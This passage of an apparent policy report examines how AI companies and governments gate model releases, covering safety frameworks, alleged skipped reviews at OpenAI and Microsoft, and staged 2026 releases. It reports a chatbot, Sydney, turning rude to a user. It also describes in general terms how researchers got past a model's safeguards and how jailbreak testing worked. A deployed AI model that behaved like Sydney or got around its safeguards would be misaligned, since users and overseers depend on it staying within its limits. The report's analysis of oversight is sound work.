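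The regular reports can arrive late, however. Each one covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a change made just after that date might not be reported for about seven months. If the company starts using a model internally between reports, the next report examines whether that decision was reasonable. This may improve later decisions, but it comes too late to stop that one.

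Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. A system card counts as a public risk analysis, so if every release comes with one, the comparison point moves up each time, and a series of modest improvements may never trigger the separate analysis.

The corresponding rule for internal models is somewhat better at catching gradual increases in risk. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model's risks of serious misbehavior or automated research significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analyzed. Because internal models without a public analysis are left out of the comparison, small increases can add up until they trigger the rule. But both rules concern new models, so giving an existing model to ten times as many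 people triggers neither, although the company promises to try hard to keep lasting changes to its safeguards from significantly increasing risk.

OpenAI's 2025 framework is better at catching new features, because it covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model. It also covers major AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance what its systems can do. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability, but it requires them during development only if the model reaches the more dangerous "Critical" level. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use, but criticized the framework for not specifying how confident the company must be in its safeguards, and said it therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

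OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that covers legal requirements, says risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which permits repeated reviews without committing the company to one after every important change. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has a separate, firmer commitment under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or new integrations increase the risk. The six-month check is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a particular change was important.

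Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, resembled Anthropic's early rule. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of further training. The third version, published in September 2025, calls for a risk assessment before a model's first external release and another if a later version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. It also extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research. Growth in users alone would not normally trigger a new assessment, and neither would a series of improvements that each seemed immaterial.

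The EU Code has the broadest trigger for updating a safety report. A company that signs it must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. Giving the model access to new tools can be enough, as can a material change in how people use it. Because the test concerns the whole case, ten small changes could together trigger an update even if none would alone. The Code also asks for lighter evaluations at points the company chooses in advance, such as when a set number of people have access. The company must complete the full assessment before it puts a model on the European market, so the requirement largely doesn't apply to a model it keeps for its own use.

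SB 53 covers releases more narrowly but addresses internal use more explicitly. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial, so they have some freedom to treat a series of changes as minor. They must also assess catastrophic risks from internal use and regularly send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, but none of these duties gives the state a veto.

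The California law excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model from what counts as deployment. A trial with 50 outside testers easily fits that exclusion. A product does not qualify just because the company calls it a "research preview", and one with a million paying customers should not, but the law sets no number of users at which testing becomes deployment. It also has no general ban on dividing a release into smaller ones, unlike environmental law, which has one for construction projects.

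## Which AI releases reached users without the safety review they were meant to have?

The clearest case is Microsoft's test of an early version of GPT-4 in India in late 2022, which began before the company's joint safety board with OpenAI had approved the model. Four other releases have drawn similar complaints, but the evidence does not show that any of them skipped a required review.

A company skips a review when it releases a model without a required approval. Late disclosure is a separate fault, since a company can review a model carefully and still tell its directors or the public too late. A small test may not need approval if the rules exempt tests of that kind.

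| Release | Who got it | Review or notice in question | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4 in Bing, late 2022 | Some users in India | Approval by the Deployment Safety Board | The test began without it |
| Three GPT-4 enhancements, winter 2022 | Unclear | Approval by the Deployment Safety Board | Altman reportedly told directors that all three had approval, but only one did |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Developers and paying ChatGPT users | Approval by the Deployment Safety Board | It went through the board, according to OpenAI's former technology chief |
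| ChatGPT, November 2022 | The public | Notice to OpenAI's directors | They had none, according to two of them |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Developers and subscribers, then the public | Published safety documentation | It appeared about three weeks later |

The Deployment Safety Board reviewed powerful models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the whole company and fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He returned within days. Much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from the 2026 trial of Musk v. Altman, in which Elon Musk accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission.

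### GPT-4 in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which was not yet public, in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI had said that this board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", according to a letter to Altman from two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024). The word "approve" implies a power to refuse, which Microsoft did not mention when it described the board.

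On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude when compared to a robot. When the user threatened to report it, it reportedly answered that nobody would listen. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic. But they resembled the ones that the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose received in February 2023, after Microsoft had opened a new version of Bing to a limited set of users.

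The complaint doesn't prove that the user was talking to GPT-4. When reporters asked about Sydney in February 2023, Microsoft said it was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. That description may have been accurate about 2020, but Microsoft did not mention GPT-4.

The subject came up again in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that some staff believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, and warned that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed. Microsoft then reversed its position. By August 8, Warren and Trahan were citing its admission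 and asking OpenAI to list every time a product had bypassed safety protocols, which would show whether India was the only case.

Microsoft's admission is the best evidence in any of the five cases, because the company had a reason to keep denying the test. Some later accounts get the date of the admission wrong. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) places it after an investigation *The New Yorker* published in April 2026, which is nearly two years too late.

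It is less clear who at OpenAI knew. According to Madhyamam's summary of that investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, but OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time. These claims could both be true if the advice came from more junior staff. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. If the leadership was unaware, Altman might not have mentioned the test because he did not know about it, though the directors later counted the episode among their reasons for distrusting him. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

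Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for artificial general intelligence, testified about the test in 2026. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model itself presented a huge risk. She objected because she thought OpenAI needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful, and to know that people were reliably following its safety processes.

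Campbell's distinction seems right. Suppose a review would block one model in 20. A company that skips the review will do no harm by it 95% of the time, and each harmless release will make the next review look less necessary. The company will have had little practice at waiting when it reaches the model the review would have stopped.

Microsoft's best defense is that a limited test in one country is how staged release is meant to work. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that Sydney's behavior in its conversation with him would have been "impossible to discover in the lab". A sensible review policy might well let a company try a model on a few hundred people without a full hearing.

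But no public description of the Deployment Safety Board's mandate contains such an exemption. And when Microsoft responded in 2024, it denied that it had used GPT-4, although it could have argued that the test needed no approval. If the November complaint did concern the same model, Microsoft also learned less from the test than it could have. Ben Schmidt, a data-visualization specialist who drew attention to the complaint, observed that the company's representative on the forum had no idea what was going on. Microsoft said its tests in India had informed its work on the new Bing, but it capped the length of conversations only after similar behavior had made news around the world.

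On this evidence, the India test evaded a required review, whether or not anyone at Microsoft intended it to. Users in India got GPT-4 before the safety board had judged it. The test is only a partial example of piecemeal evasion, though, because Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models that the board did eventually review. The case also shows a weakness in a veto shared by two companies. Microsoft had a copy of the model and a search engine to put it in, so the board could hold back a release only if Microsoft chose to wait for its approval.

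### Three enhancements and one approval

In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later found that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI of an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who drew on insiders' accounts.

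If the account is accurate, the directors were mistaken about two of the three enhancements, so they could not have known to ask why the safety board had withheld its approval or whether OpenAI meant to go ahead without it.

The account does not show that the other two enhancements reached anyone before the safety board approved them. OpenAI might have dropped them, changed them or waited for approval. Altman might also have misunderstood the status of the reviews, or expected approvals that had not yet arrived. To show that OpenAI skipped a review, one would need to know when each enhancement became available and when the safety board approved it.

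This is an allegation of misreporting, and evasion hasn't been shown. It is still serious, because directors who learn the results of a safety review only from the chief executive can't independently tell when one is missing. Toner discovered the discrepancy, but a less persistent director might not have. The simplest protection would have been for the safety board to send its decisions to the directors itself.

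### GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle longer documents, in November 2023. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, later testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether what Altman told her was true, as she understood it, Murati said no.

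Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, and confirmed that he and Altman were saying different things. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board. Peters does not name the model, but McCauley gave the jury a matching account and identified it as GPT-4 Turbo.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, described the outcome differently. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, he contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review after falsely telling others that it didn't need one. Molo was questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was giving an opinion on the facts Molo supplied, and he did not testify that they were true.

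Murati's account is better evidence than Molo's about whether the review happened. She was there, she spoke under oath, and she says she arranged the review herself. Her account was also less useful to Musk. Unless someone produces a record showing otherwise, GPT-4 Turbo should count as a release that nearly missed its review.

Some press reports have merged this case with the Indian test. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that McCauley testified that Altman wrongly said GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review "before its launch in India". Slashdot's summary of the same testimony, *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, does not mention India. The two events were about a year apart and involved different models. In India, Microsoft ran a test before the safety board had approved the model. With GPT-4 Turbo, Altman allegedly gave Murati false information, and she sent the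 model to the safety board anyway. Combining the two suggests that OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo in India without a review, which neither set of evidence supports.

The disagreement between Altman and Kwon may have an innocent explanation. GPT-4 Turbo was a new version of a model that the safety board had already reviewed, and people can reasonably differ about when a new version needs a new review. A lawyer's tentative remark on that question could have become a firm conclusion by the time Altman repeated it. This is speculation, and the statement Murati heard would still be incorrect. The review depended on one executive deciding to check, when a written decision from the legal department, with reasons, would have prevented the misunderstanding or exposed the falsehood.

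### How much weight the testimony can bear

Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Altman disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest. According to Tech Brew, his lawyers complained in a legal brief that Molo was parading unsubstantiated claims. These general denials don't explain what Kwon had said about GPT-4 Turbo or why Altman told the directors that three enhancements had approval.

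OpenAI can also point to an outside investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which it hired after Altman's return to examine the firing. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had found the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that her greatest concern about the episode was the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened.

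Toner's testimony partly agrees with WilmerHale. She said that no single event had caused the firing, and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. But concerns about trust and safety are hard to separate here. McCauley told the court that the directors had little confidence that they could make informed decisions with the information they received. Directors in that position cannot oversee safety reviews well, even if every product so far has been harmless.

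Several witnesses had interests of their own. Musk owns a competing AI company, Murati founded another, and Schizer estimated that Musk's side paid him between $300,000 and $375,000. Toner and McCauley were defending their decision to fire Altman. But Murati and Campbell had both supported Altman's return in 2023, which makes it harder to dismiss them as longstanding opponents. Campbell also conceded under cross-examination that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company.

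The trial was a poor place to settle such questions because the jury was considering whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Fortune, 2026). The testimony is useful evidence of what each witness saw or did, but an audit of OpenAI's reviews would need the safety board's own records.

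### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free public "research preview". Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she was not surprised, because she was used to the directors not being well informed. She took it as a sign that Altman did not want to help them oversee the company.

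Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes Zilis as saying that the directors "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board of directors after the firing, replied to Toner in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that ChatGPT had been a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. On this view, OpenAI had only added a chat window to an existing model, so the directors had no new model to consider.

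This is a fair argument about the model's abilities, since people could use GPT-3.5 to write spam before ChatGPT. It is weaker when applied to the release, because a stage also depends on who has access and in what form. GPT-3.5 had mainly served developers, whereas ChatGPT was free and required no technical knowledge. Altman announced within a week that it had passed a million users. Harms that depend on many ordinary people using a model, such as students handing in generated essays or patients trusting bad medical advice, became much more likely, even if the underlying model was no more capable.

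OpenAI may not have foreseen this. The lack of notice is easier to understand if its staff expected a modest experiment. Boards do not normally approve every product, so staff would have had little reason to think the directors would want a say.

The reported testimony contains no evidence that a rule required the directors to approve ChatGPT, or that the Deployment Safety Board should have reviewed it and did not. According to Slashdot, one director testified that their concern was Altman's leadership and his relationships with investors, so the product's safety was apparently not their main worry. The ChatGPT launch was therefore a failure to inform the people responsible for oversight, but there is no proof that OpenAI evaded a safety review. The practical effect can still be similar. The directors controlled OpenAI and could have asked for a delay, but they had no chance to do so because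 they learned about the launch from Twitter.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it "experimental" and describing it as its most intelligent model. Developers and paying subscribers got it first, and within a week Google had opened it to free users of its Gemini app. The release came without a model card, the document in which a developer reports what a model can do, how it was tested and what risks remain.

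Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, explained the omission to the technology site TechCrunch in early April. She said Google used limited experimental releases to collect feedback on a model and improve it before a full launch. She also said Google had already done safety tests, including adversarial ones, and planned to publish the model card when Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available. The first model card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. Some outside experts complained that it contained too little detail to judge the model's safety.

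In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google DeepMind of breaking promises that it and other developers made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul, including one to be open about how they assess risks. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

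The parliamentarians had a good case about timing. Publishing safety information is partly meant to let outsiders find mistakes, and they can do little to protect the first users if it comes out three weeks after the model. Doshi's description of a limited release fits the first few days better than the period after anyone with a Google account could try the model. If documentation is due only at "general availability", a company can serve the whole public for months before it has to publish any.

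Google published the model card about two months before it declared the model generally available in June, so it did not take full advantage of that rule. The Seoul commitments also set no deadline for publishing a model card, so it is debatable whether Google broke them or only fell short of their spirit.

The public record shows that Google disclosed its test results late, but not that it skipped a safety review. Google says it tested the model before release, and critics mainly complained that they could not see the results. No outside body could block the release, so there was no veto to evade. For those three weeks, though, people outside the company had only Google's assurance that it had done the tests. Even if a late model card confirms that tests took place, it can't show whether outsiders would have asked for a delay had it been published earlier.

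## Does giving a model to selected users first make its release safer?

Giving a model to selected users first can make its release safer if those users fix weaknesses that attackers would otherwise exploit, or if the developer tests the safeguards that will later protect everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI each did some of this in 2026. It is harder to tell whether either had to meet a clear standard before widening access, although the US government showed in June that it could stop a release.

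### What a restricted first stage can do

A restricted first stage can give defenders a head start. Large programs contain flaws that nobody has noticed, and an AI model good at finding and exploiting them helps whoever has it. If the organizations that maintain the software get the model first, they can find and confirm the flaws, write patches to fix them, and persuade users to install the patches. Attackers who get a similar model later will have fewer flaws to exploit. This works only for weaknesses that someone can repair in advance. It does much less against biological weapons, because nobody can remove people's vulnerability to them in a few weeks.

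Restricting access also limits the damage a model can do while its developer tests the safeguards, and it lets the developer know who the users are. Knowing who is asking matters for hacking requests because a security team and a criminal may ask for the same thing. A developer that has checked a customer's identity can let the model answer more freely, and can close the account if the customer abuses the answers.

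Helping defenders can conflict with testing the model's safeguards. Defenders need the model's dangerous abilities, so they need a version with few safeguards. But to learn whether the safeguards will hold up in public, the developer has to test a version that has them. Months of safe use by defenders are therefore weak evidence that the public version will be safe.

The table compares two restricted first stages with a withdrawal that the US government forced on Anthropic.

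| | Mythos Preview, before Fable 5 | Fable 5, withdrawn and restored | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | April 7 to June 9 | June 12 to July 1 | June 26 to July 9 |
| Length | Nine weeks | 19 days | 13 days |
| Who allowed wider access | Anthropic | US government | US government |
| Condition published beforehand | Safeguards that reliably prevent misuse | None | None in OpenAI's announcement |
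| Reported repairs | New safeguards and patches to partners' software | A filter against one bypass | Unspecified changes |
| Outside tests | Some before wider access, some after | Before access returned | Before and during the preview |

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it was withholding general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. It instead used the model in a defensive security program, described in *Project Glasswing*. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups working on open-source security.

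Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class to all its users once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. But it did not give a test for "reliably", which can mean many things.

By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also wrote that the bottleneck was now confirming flaws, telling the people responsible and patching them, rather than finding them.

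The rate at which defenders can repair flaws limits what a head start can achieve. If they find 1,000 flaws a week and can repair 600, after nine weeks they will have repaired 5,400 and 3,600 will be waiting. If they search twice as fast, they will still have repaired 5,400, but 12,600 will be waiting. In its June 2 update, Anthropic reported how many flaws its partners had found, but the number they had repaired would be better evidence that the restricted stage made anyone safer. The company also said that many partners were using the model to write patches, and that it planned to shift its support from finding flaws toward fixing them.

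In the same update, Anthropic said that general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from finding no safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version.

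One plausible explanation is that on June 2 Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and by June 9 it had settled for strong ones. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. When a request concerns hacking, or most topics in biology and chemistry, a weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic said at the launch that these classifiers were stricter than it would like and would catch harmless requests, though they affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company had also doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, so the work may have been nearly finished on June 2. But neither announcement identifies what the safeguards had to pass that week, and the public record does not show why June 9 was the right date.

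Anthropic had evidence that the safeguards worked. In a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find weaknesses, testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about hacking, and the model complied with none of them, even when the tester used 30 known jailbreaks. However, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model anyway, arguing that nobody can make a model completely resistant and that it aimed to make attacks slow and costly enough to catch.

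The developer gave the public Fable 5, a newer model than the Mythos Preview its partners had been using. On June 9 the partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards against hacking lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, as still limited to a small set of vetted organizations. This arrangement makes sense because defenders keep the full abilities while everyone else gets a safer version.

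But Fable 5, the safer version, was released less gradually than the other, even though it is the one that strangers would attack. Some customers tried it early, then on June 9 it became available everywhere. Anthropic planned to release it to subscribers in stages, but only because it expected more demand than its computers could handle.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

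The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only enabled routine defensive work that its deliberately broad classifiers happened to block.

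Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which stops this technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. According to the company, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned the next day.

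The withdrawal led to a specific repair, which outsiders tested before access returned. It is much less clear that the repair was why access returned. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, blocking the technique removed little danger. In his letter about the June 26 decision, Lutnick cited progress in negotiations and Anthropic's willingness to work on standards for security assessments. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. Any of these may have mattered more than the repair.

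The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the government can now suspend a company's main product under criteria the public has never seen. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, likewise called the letter "standardless". Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

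The company has since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily people can find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion. Such a scale could have given both sides specific criteria to argue about in June, though the companies drafting it have an interest in setting a high bar for government action.

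Because Anthropic hosts Fable 5, it could withdraw the model even after deploying it to what it says were hundreds of millions of people. It might have avoided the disruption by first giving the safeguarded version to people like the Amazon researchers, whose employer was already a Glasswing partner, though they might not have found the same technique in time.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch, but the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had made such a request before an American company released a model.

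The preview began on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it merely informed the government. Other accounts describe a stronger government role. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to clear customers first. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that officials approved them one by one. The Stack, also citing Bloomberg, says that there were 20 partners.

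OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. It accepted the preview as the surest way to a general release "in the coming weeks". OpenAI was therefore planning to widen access before it had learned anything from the preview. Its announcement named no result that would change the plan, so if anyone could block the wider release on safety grounds, it was the government.

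OpenAI wanted the preview to test whether the safeguards would constrain misuse and whether they would let honest users do their work. Twenty known partners can help a lot with testing the effect on honest users, because a company that checks its own code for flaws will soon notice if the model keeps refusing. But these partners were presumably not trying to commit crimes, so testing whether the safeguards constrained misuse depended mostly on people and programs that imitated attackers.

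Much of that work came before the preview. OpenAI announced on June 26 that it had already run automated attacks against its safeguards for the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip. IT Brief UK reported about the same figure at the general release, so the figure is not evidence that the preview added much automated testing. Outside experts had also attacked the safeguards before the preview, and OpenAI said they would continue during it.

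The government gave its approval by July 7, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released the models widely on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). That day Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune (2026). This is some evidence that the delay improved the release. But Altman gave less detail than OpenAI did when it paused its long-running internal model and described what had gone wrong and how it had responded. His remark does not establish which changes the government required, or whether the partners' experience led to any of them. The record also does not show what persuaded officials to agree to wider access.

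### A veto with unpublished rules

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary process for companies to share advanced models with the government before release. The order explicitly ruled out using it to create a licensing requirement. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began that the process did not exist yet.

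Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August, that the government created a licensing system anyway. He treats the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI may have agreed freely to limit GPT-5.6, but it did so two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's best model. Conner is inferring OpenAI's motives, though the inference is reasonable.

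The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it again in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal site Lawfare. Outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. A ban on sharing would remove one of the best sources of outside evidence about safety, since Britain's AI Security Institute helped test both Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

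The government's power to refuse a release is better established than any company committee's, because it has stopped one against the developer's wishes. But when the rules are secret, outsiders cannot check that a safety veto rests on safety grounds, as it should. Conner gives the hypothetical example of an administration that lets its own party's national committee use a new model before an election and keeps it from the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened. Conner would keep the power, and proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

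Published rules would also show what triggers a review. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a threshold based on computing power should be only a first screen, and that officials should also consider how a company releases a model and how many people it reaches.

### Gemini 4

Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026 and then released two different models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. Releasing new models is not the same as moving Argon to its next stage. Google may have used its experience with Argon to make the later models safer, which would be iterative deployment, or it may just have had new products ready. The sequence of releases does not show which explanation is right. That would require knowing what Google had said it was waiting for and what Argon's first users found.

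### Was the caution marketing?

Withholding a model can make it sound impressive. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI's promotion of GPT-2. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a skeptic who suspected the claims were "overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model.

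Some outsiders could test Claude Mythos Preview during the restricted stage, including the AI Security Institute. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once.

The fullest outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), appeared on June 11, two days after Fable 5's release, so it could not have informed Anthropic's decision. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguished the skill of finding a flaw from the skill of writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

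Epoch AI combined about 15 exploit tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a wide 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI also found that reports of the two models being equally good often relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or from tests that were too easy to separate the two.

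The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organizations that used Mythos Preview, recorded serious flaws rose to about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic was also paying for a lot of searching, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the project had used before.

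Anthropic had a good reason to keep Mythos Preview from attackers, because the model was better at writing exploits. Anthropic's case that defenders needed this particular model is weaker. Some of the benefit of Project Glasswing may have come from the $100 million in credits, and a developer could fund a similar search with a model that is already public. But Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Both save human time, which matters because the main obstacle was a shortage of people to confirm and patch flaws.

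Anthropic may still have had a marketing motive, but marketing does not explain the GPT-5.6 preview well, since Altman announced it as "bad news". However, 13 days is a short time to learn anything, and less than the several weeks Solaiman considered the usual minimum for substantial research.

### Who gets chosen?

Selecting users tends to favor large companies. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, described Project Glasswing as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies. That leaves out the 40 or so other organizations with access, but the best-known partners were among the richest companies in the world. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best model for programming in general, not just for security, so the partners could gain an advantage over smaller competitors that had to wait.

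One reply is that large suppliers protect many people besides themselves. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it was adding in June, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people. If a developer can support only 50 organizations at first, it should probably start with suppliers like these.

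This reply works less well for a small hospital or water company that runs old software and has nobody to install patches. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations would need the most advanced tools, but Project Glasswing had only about 200 members even after the June expansion. Admitting more groups would not close that gap quickly. Paying people to repair widely used open-source software might do more, and Anthropic said it was discussing how to expand such work.

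Trusted users also differ from the people who get access later. They have skilled staff, ordinary business reasons for using the model and a relationship with the developer that they want to keep. If they use the model without incident, that shows responsible professionals can use it safely, but its safeguards could still fail against thousands of anonymous attackers. The Amazon bypass came to light within three days of Fable 5's general release, after selected partners had used Mythos Preview for nine weeks.

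Developers can hire adversarial testers to look for misuse without giving criminals early access. The evidence about misuse then comes from those tests, and the developer should not count the selected partners' good behavior as further proof that the model is safe. The partners' use is better evidence of how often the safeguards block legitimate requests. But a sample of security professionals won't show how often the filters interrupt a biology student, which is a reason to include some ordinary users in a second stage, with the safeguards on.

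### When rivals catch up

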